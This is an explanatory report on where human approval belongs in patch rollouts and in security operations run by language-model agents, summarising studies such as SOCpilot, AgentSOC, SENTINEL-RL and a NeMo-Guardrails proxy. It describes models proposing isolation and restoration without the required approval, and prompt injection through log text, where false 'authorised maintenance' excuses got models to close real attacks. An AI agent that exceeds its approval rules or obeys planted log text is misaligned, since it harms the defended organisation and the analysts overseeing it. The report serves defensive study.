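The government guide *Safe Software Deployment* (CISA, FBI and ACSC, 2024) generalises these lessons for software makers. It recommends that they use each update internally first, then release it to a few customers, and then widen the release gradually, with a way to stop it in an emergency. It also advises them to consider how fast to release an urgent security fix compared with a routine update.

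### Two patches that nobody installed in time

Waiting to patch can do just as much harm. On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry worm began encrypting files on unpatched Windows computers around the world. It disrupted hospitals in England, leading to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments by an official estimate. Microsoft had released the patch for supported versions of Windows on 14 March, 59 days earlier.

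The US credit bureau Equifax had a similar failure that spring. A patch for Apache Struts, software that ran one of its websites, came out on 7 March. By 10 March outsiders had found the flaw on the site, and in May intruders began stealing data. They took personal details of about 147 million people, and in 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million.

Slow approval doesn't explain either case very well. Both patches would have been in place weeks before the attacks that did the damage, even if they had taken the eleven-day route through the board. At Equifax, the security team told staff to install the patch within 48 hours, but the message didn't reach the right person and a scan failed to find the vulnerable system.

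Equifax's failure also shows a limit of automatic deployment. Software can't patch a machine that is missing from its inventory, so part of the remedy is a better inventory. With a good inventory, automatic deployment would have helped because it doesn't depend on someone reading an email.

### Does outside approval reduce failures?

DORA tested the value of approval boards in its 2019 *State of DevOps* survey, which asked people who work on software how their organisations approve changes and how often changes cause failures. It found "no evidence" that a more formal approval process was associated with a lower failure rate. It did find support for a link between more approvals and slower, larger releases, which DORA expects to carry more risk. Redgate, which sells database tools, reproduces these findings.

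Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* adds that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. This figure makes external approval look worse than it is, because DORA sorts teams partly by how quickly and often they release software, as Fowler explains in *State Of Dev Ops Report*. An approval board that delays releases by a week will push a team towards the low group even if it prevents some failures.

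Fowler also describes how DORA tests statistically whether its questions measure what they are meant to. That makes the answers more consistent, but they still depend on what people remember and report. The organisations also chose their own approval processes, so those with approval boards may differ from the others in other ways.

Suppose 20 percent of a bank's complicated changes would fail without an approval board, and the board halves that rate. A small firm with simpler changes and no board also has a 10 percent failure rate. A survey comparing them would show no difference, even though the board prevents half the failures the bank would otherwise have. DORA could reduce this problem by comparing similar organisations, but only an experiment could rule it out. A broken web page and a lost payroll also each count as one failure in the failure rate.

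Software companies also have an interest in the result. New Relic, which sells monitoring tools, sponsored the 2019 report (New Relic, 2019). The survey covered teams that release their own software, who know far more about a change than a company installing another firm's patch. It is fair evidence that approval boards slow changes down, but weaker evidence that they don't prevent failures.

Under DORA's recommendations, a colleague still reviews each change, and the board coordinates teams and decides trade-offs that need senior approval, such as between speed and business risk. DORA also warns against adding approvals after every outage, because the delays lead to larger releases, which can cause more outages.

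### What people should approve

In the CrowdStrike case, a board would probably have approved the file. Several similar files had worked, the feature had passed a stress test in March, and the checking program had found nothing wrong. CrowdStrike gave these reasons for releasing the file, and a board would look for the same evidence before classing something as a standard change. The fault was a missing 21st value, which the managers couldn't have seen in a meeting.

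The easiest way to catch the fault would have been to test the actual file on one ordinary Windows computer, which would very likely have crashed. But tests cover only what the people writing them think of, as the 12 test cases showed, so a staged rollout is still needed to catch faults that appear on real computers. A staged rollout can miss faults that take weeks to show, such as an error in the annual accounts, and a board member from the finance department might know what to ask about those.

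The board would have been most useful earlier, when CrowdStrike chose to send configuration files to every customer at once. It could reasonably have rejected that rule without understanding any particular file. Organisations that install patches can likewise have people approve the rollout rule and software apply it. The table gives one reasonable way to divide the work for patches with a short deadline.

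| System | Who decides, and what | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Office laptops | The board approves the groups, waiting times and health checks once | The rollout continues while the checks pass |
| Web server open to the internet | After a test on a copy, the on-call engineer has a short veto window | The software installs the patch |
| Payroll server | Its owner chooses an hour before the deadline | The software uses the last maintenance window before the deadline |
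| Factory controller or hospital monitor | A plant engineer or clinician approves the installation | Staff restrict outside access to the device and escalate the request |

The web server has the shortest wait because outsiders can reach it, even though a bad patch there would be more visible than one on a laptop. If the patch fails its test on the copy, the engineer can take the server off the internet or block the vulnerable function while the vendor fixes the patch.

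A company can check this division against its own records. For each faulty change in the past year, staff can note whether the board, a test, the first group of computers or a customer's complaint exposed the fault. They can also record how long each patch waited for approval and how many requests the board refused for a reason that later proved correct.

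## Where do approval checkpoints sit when the responder is a language-model agent?

A board can approve a patch rollout rule, and a SOC can approve a playbook, because each can read the whole procedure before it runs. Anyone can read LimaCharlie's playbook and see what it will do if the analyst clicks Approve, clicks Deny or doesn't answer. A language-model agent has no such list of steps. It reads the logs, forms a view of the attack, chooses an action, and then uses the result to choose the next one.

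Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, built an agent of this kind on a fairly small language model. It reads the alerts and estimates which of six goals the response has reached, such as containing the attack, preserving evidence and restoring service. It then proposes several actions, simulates the outcome of each, and picks the one with the shortest predicted recovery. If the next real alerts differ from its predictions, it revises its estimate of the attack and plans again. Gao and colleagues report that the agent recovered up to 23 percent faster than leading general-purpose models on incident logs from earlier research.

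The agent's objective is to minimise recovery time. That objective includes no penalty for isolating the wrong machine, so an approval step or some other limit has to account for that mistake.

### Checking the plan, the tool call or the result

In one example from the paper by Gao and colleagues, ransomware has infected a server. The response plan is to disconnect the server, block the attacker's address, search for other infected machines, copy the server's disk as evidence and then wipe it. The plan also requires staff to take any other infected machines offline and wipe them.

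A person who checks the whole plan before it starts can see whether the steps are in the right order. Wiping the disk before copying it, for example, would destroy the evidence. But that person would also be approving the wiping of other machines before anyone knows how many there are or what they do.

A person or a fixed rule can check each tool call, which is the agent's request to another program to do something. This check would show exactly which machine the agent is about to wipe. But the order of the steps is harder to judge one call at a time, and an agent that makes dozens of calls could soon send an analyst more requests than they can judge.

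Checking the result means finding out whether the server has stopped contacting the attacker and whether anything else has broken. This can catch a mistaken isolation in time to reverse it, but it would catch a mistaken disk wipe too late. A SOC could therefore approve the plan once, require approval for each call that destroys data, and check the results of the other calls.

### From copilots to agents that act

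Early security assistants based on language models, often called copilots, mainly summarised alerts and suggested responses. *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes Microsoft Security Copilot as an advisory tool that leaves decisions to people. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes Security Copilot's Guided Response feature as agents that operate the software for collecting alerts and responding to attacks.

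A buyer couldn't tell from those two descriptions which actions run without approval. Microsoft's documentation is clearer about automatic attack disruption, which acts without approval even at the "Semi" levels.

Some designs from 2026 would give an agent similar freedom. Roy and Singh want their agent to carry out lower-risk responses by itself. But Gao and colleagues describe language-model agents for defence as still largely academic research, with an IBM investigation service as an early commercial example. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) say in *SENTINEL-RL* that commercial products have moved faster than peer-reviewed tests of them. Most public measurements therefore come from research prototypes.

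### 466 actions with no recorded approval

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested a check on the model's proposed plan. Two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each proposed responses to 200 closed incidents from a real SOC in the financial sector, but couldn't carry them out. They chose from five actions: collect evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator passwords, block an outside address and restore a machine. Isolating and restoring required approval.

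Each model planned a response to every incident twice, once with the SOC's rules in the prompt and once without, for a total of 800 plans. A rule checker then read each plan and removed any isolation or restoration step that had no approval in the case file. The checker was an ordinary program, so the same plan always produced the same result.

| Model | Plans with a violation, without the rules in the prompt | Plans with a violation, with the rules in the prompt |
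|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

Adding the rules made Claude's plans much worse and GPT's slightly better. Barbieri and colleagues don't establish why. A rule about restoring machines might remind a model that restoring is an option, but that is a guess. A SOC can't assume that a model will follow a rule just because it is in the prompt.

The checker removed 466 actions, 431 restorations and 35 isolations. It also had rules about missing containment steps and collecting evidence before restoring a machine, but no plan broke them, so the study tested only the approval rules.

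A "violation" here means an action with no approval recorded in the released case file. A supervisor may have approved the same action by phone or in an internal system that the researchers couldn't publish. The models also couldn't propose isolating a machine only if a manager agreed, because the checker accepted only a list of actions. A copilot is supposed to propose actions for a person to approve, so many of the 466 "violations" may have been reasonable suggestions.

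The SOC's own analysts had no violations in the same 200 incidents, but this doesn't show that they always obtained approval. The study's method almost guaranteed their large apparent advantage over the models. The analysts' records included 191 isolation tasks, which the study treated as approved because of how it translated tasks into actions, without checking approval logs. None of the analysts' tasks translated into restoring a machine, so they couldn't break the rule behind 431 of the 466 removals.

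The study also reports that removing the 466 actions didn't reduce the share of the analysts' actions that the plans covered. This follows from the counts, because the checker removed 431 restorations and 35 isolations, exactly as many of each as the models had proposed without a match in the analysts' records. Removing actions that the analysts never took can't lower that share.

Barbieri and colleagues also considered sending the 466 actions to a person instead of deleting them. This would preserve any good suggestions among the actions, but someone would have to judge each one, adding about six approval requests for every ten plans.

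An approval rule also can't catch an action that the model leaves out. Across the 800 plans, the models omitted 515 password resets that the analysts' records contained. If an intruder has stolen an administrator's password, leaving it unchanged could do more harm than an unnecessary isolation, but the omission wouldn't trigger an approval request. A checker could require a reset in certain cases if the SOC can define those cases in advance.

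### Why the faster policy contained fewer attacks

Canale simulated what happens when a language model's verdict triggers containment directly. The simulation covered two days and 73 attacks on an invented company network. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under another, the software isolated the machine or account if the model called the alert malicious with at least 80 percent confidence, closed the alert if the model called it benign, and sent the rest to a person.

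| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Human reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 of 73 | 28.7 minutes | 76 |
| The model's verdict triggers containment | 17 of 73 | 8.9 minutes | 6 |

The automatic policy was about 20 minutes faster but contained only about half as many attacks. Both policies missed many attacks because the detection software raised alerts on only 39 of the 73. The difference in attacks contained probably comes mostly from alerts that the model closed, since language models dismissed 12 to 17 of those 39 attacks in the triage tests mentioned earlier. Canale doesn't name the model used in the containment comparison, so it is uncertain exactly how much these mistakes contributed.

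The two medians also describe different sets of attacks. The model may have contained the obvious ones, which people might also have handled quickly.

The automatic policy took 16 actions a day, and two of them (about one in eight) hit legitimate activity, such as an engineer dealing with an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95 percent improved this only slightly, to 14 actions a day with 1.3 of them wrong (about one in eleven).

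The model's stated confidence is a poor basis for an approval gate. Canale also trained several small models for this work, and all of them gave 90 percent confidence for every answer. With such a model, a threshold of 80 percent would let through every "malicious" verdict, and one of 95 percent would let through none.

The simulation may overstate how well the human reviewers would perform. It gave them a delay drawn from an assumed pattern of working hours, but Canale doesn't describe any errors in their judgement. If they had refused to contain 17 percent of real attacks, as the analysts did in the test by Moosmann and colleagues, they would have contained about 27 instead of 32, which is still well above 17.

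A SOC could let the model contain threats without letting it close alerts. A "malicious" verdict would trigger containment immediately, and a person would review every other alert, including those the model calls benign. In this simulation, that should contain at least as many attacks as human review alone, and some of them sooner. Analysts would review about 60 alerts a day instead of 76. They would save much less time than under the fully automatic policy, because most of the time saved there comes from letting the model close alerts.

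The study has a single author. Its simulated company had about 49 attacks a day among 200 employees, far more than a real one would. With fewer attacks, a larger share of the automatic actions would be mistakes. The detection software also did much worse on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where it found the attackers' activity only once, even with up to 100 false alarms a day. The comparison is mainly useful for showing how a model can miss attacks by closing alerts, and the exact numbers would change on another network.

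### Tiers and short menus

Three other designs limit which actions an agent can take alone.

| Design | What can run without a person | What waits for a person | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSOC, Roy and Singh | Responses with a lower expected impact on the business | Responses with a high expected impact | One worked example on an invented network of 50 nodes, with no action carried out |
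| SENTINEL-RL, Vallabhaneni and colleagues | Look-ups, and reversible containment after a second language model checks the evidence | Actions such as disconnecting a machine | Detection accuracy and speed |
| NeMo-Guardrails proxy, Koutidis and colleagues | Depends on the settings | Every action, in the live test | A filter for planted text, and responses to 54 test alerts |

AgentSOC uses a language model to suggest explanations for an alert, then checks them against a map of the company's machines and permissions. In the worked example, a finance employee's account requests access to a database server that it has never used before. The system ranks possible responses with this formula:

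score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

Isolating the employee's computer scores 0.599, disabling the account 0.498 and only monitoring it 0.105, so the system recommends isolation. The formula leaves out p, the chance that the alert is a real attack. The model assigned a confidence of 0.74 to its preferred explanation, a stolen password, but isolation would have scored the same if that confidence had been 0.2.

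The weights also strongly favour action. If isolating the computer had the maximum business impact of 1, it would still score 0.344, more than three times monitoring's score. AgentSOC therefore depends on its separate policy check to send a high-impact response to an analyst.

The map can also lead the system to rule out an innocent explanation. AgentSOC rejected a harmless configuration error as the cause because it found no service or task that linked the employee to the server. If the employee had changed jobs that morning and nobody had updated the records, the system could wrongly reject an innocent explanation for the same reason. An analyst who phoned the finance department might discover the change, but under AgentSOC's rules a low-impact response might never go to an analyst.

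SENTINEL-RL gives the language model less influence. A separate program, trained by trial and error on records of logins between machines, chooses what to investigate and reaches a verdict. The language model explains the recommendation to the analyst, and a second language model checks whether the evidence supports it.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the approval boundary. In its description of the architecture, the system can't change anything on the network until a person clicks a button. In its description of the tiers, reversible containment runs automatically once the second language model has checked it. A SOC would have to decide which account to follow before using the design. It would also have to decide which tier host isolation belongs in, because Vallabhaneni and colleagues list disconnecting a machine as irreversible, although staff can usually reconnect it.

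In tests on the Los Alamos records, 91 percent of the system's positive verdicts were correct, and it found 87 percent of the labelled attack events. The researchers don't say how many harmless cases the test included, so the system's precision on a normal day could be much lower. The initial alert requires 25 logins from one machine within ten seconds, so a slower intruder wouldn't trigger it.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds for the full cycle, including human approval, but their breakdown stops when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen. It therefore leaves out the time the analyst takes to read the recommendation and decide. Choosing the action took 0.04 seconds, and writing the explanation took 3.8 seconds. The test didn't measure whether the explanation improved decisions or whether the tiers prevented any mistakes.

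Koutidis and colleagues let the agent request only six actions: block an address, stop a program, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable an account or run a script that staff have prepared. The agent supplies only the target, such as an address. Ordinary software checks that the target has the right format and then writes the command, so the agent can't invent a new one.

In the live test, the agent proposed 41 actions in response to the 54 alerts. The system held all 41 for manual approval and carried out none. For simulated password guessing, the agent correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. In another scenario, it proposed stopping a program but gave the wrong identifier, and the researchers say the format check would have rejected that proposal.

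A third scenario involved an intruder using a real employee's account. The researchers expected the agent to disable the account, but four times it proposed blocking the intruder's address instead. Koutidis and colleagues count this as a success for the short menu, because blocking an address is a permitted action. The menu did prevent a dangerous command, but it did not ensure the right response, since the intruder could log in again from another address.

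The format check has a similar limit. It would accept a payroll supplier's address as readily as an attacker's, since both are valid. Someone would still need to know whose address it is, or the software would need a list of addresses it must never block.

### What official guidance covers

Restricted menus have a precedent in official guidance for factories and utilities. According to Koutidis and colleagues, NIST's 2023 guidance on industrial control systems (Special Publication 800-82, revision 3) limits automated containment to actions that operators have vetted. They say IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial automation, follows the same principle. Their own design hasn't yet controlled any industrial equipment.

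A SOC could extend Nelson and colleagues' advice on assigning authority to cover an agent by listing the actions it may take, the machines it may act on and the person responsible for each permission. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's caution about inexperienced security teams seems at least as relevant here, because an agent that chooses its own steps is harder to supervise than a playbook.

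### Planted text in the logs

Unlike fixed playbooks, agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text meant to change what the language model does. The attacker can put this text in logs, because logs contain text that outsiders wrote, such as the name of a program, a typed command or the description that a browser sends to a website.

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to "instruction boundary collapse", a failure to keep instructions separate from data. A playbook's code is separate from the log it reads, but a language model receives its instructions and the log as one stream of text and may treat part of the log as an instruction.

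Koutidis and colleagues tried to filter out hostile text with NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for checking a language model's inputs and outputs. They hid 200 hostile texts in log entries. The language model alone caught 50 of them, and adding the filter raised that to 189. The filtered system wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines. The filter increased the median time per request from 0.3 to 14 seconds, which matters little if a person then has ten minutes to approve the action. Using a smaller model to decide which entries needed the full check cut the median to 0.2 seconds, but the system then caught only 58 percent of the hostile texts.

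Those texts came from public collections of harmful requests, some of them disguised with unusual characters or encoding. An attacker may do better with a believable excuse. In tests by Canale, fixed phrases that ordered the model to ignore an alert almost never worked. A second test used an automated attacker that could see the model's verdict, rewrite its text and try again. Its successful texts described the activity as authorised maintenance or a routine check.

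Within eight attempts, this attacker got a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to close 56 percent of the attacks that the model hadn't already closed by mistake. A fixed rule that let the model close only lower-risk alerts, and only with high confidence, reduced the share to 30 percent. A stronger model, Gemini 4, closed 17 percent within four attempts, or 8 percent with the rule. Real attackers would usually find this harder because they can't see the verdict after each attempt. Most failed attempts also made the model call the activity malicious.

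The filter that Koutidis and colleagues tested might not stop a false excuse. It is designed to block log entries that contain instructions and pass those that describe an event, and an excuse looks like a description.

A second source of evidence gives better protection. Canale also tested the attack on a complete detection system in which one intrusion could raise several alerts. The attacker tried to hide seven attacks but hid none completely, because each raised another alert that the attacker's text couldn't affect. The sample is small, but the result supports the earlier case for independent signals. SENTINEL-RL's second language model gives weaker protection than an independent signal if it reads the same planted text as the first.

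### What the approver needs to see

The same excuse may mislead an analyst who reads only the agent's summary. Suppose an intruder runs a password-stealing program on the laptop and names it after an approved repair. The agent might report that the program "appears to be part of authorised maintenance". The analyst would then take the intruder's claim for the agent's conclusion, with no sign that it came from the program's name. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial often accepted wrong verdicts that came with a plausible reason.

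Checking that the agent hasn't invented its evidence wouldn't show whether it has interpreted that evidence correctly. In Canale's triage tests, the language models cited only events that were in the evidence, but they misinterpreted them and closed many cases that were real attacks.

The summary can also be correct when the action is wrong. In the live test by Koutidis and colleagues, "stop the malicious program" would have accurately described the agent's intention, but the identifier in the request didn't belong to that program. The approver therefore needs to see the exact target as well as the reason for acting on it.

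An approval request could show the original log entries beside the summary and mark any text that the suspected intruder could have written. The playbook can also check some claims before requesting approval. If the agent relies on a maintenance ticket, the playbook can look up the ticket number, machine and scheduled time in the company's records. If there is no match, the analyst would see "no matching ticket" next to the claim that the work was authorised.

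An analyst who sees only the agent's requests for action never sees the alerts it has closed. A SOC can give analysts a random sample of those alerts without showing the agent's verdict. If the agent closes 80 alerts a day and an analyst checks eight of them, an attack that raised only one alert has a 10 percent chance of being in the sample. That is too low to catch a particular intrusion reliably, but over several weeks the SOC could estimate how often the agent closes alerts about real attacks.
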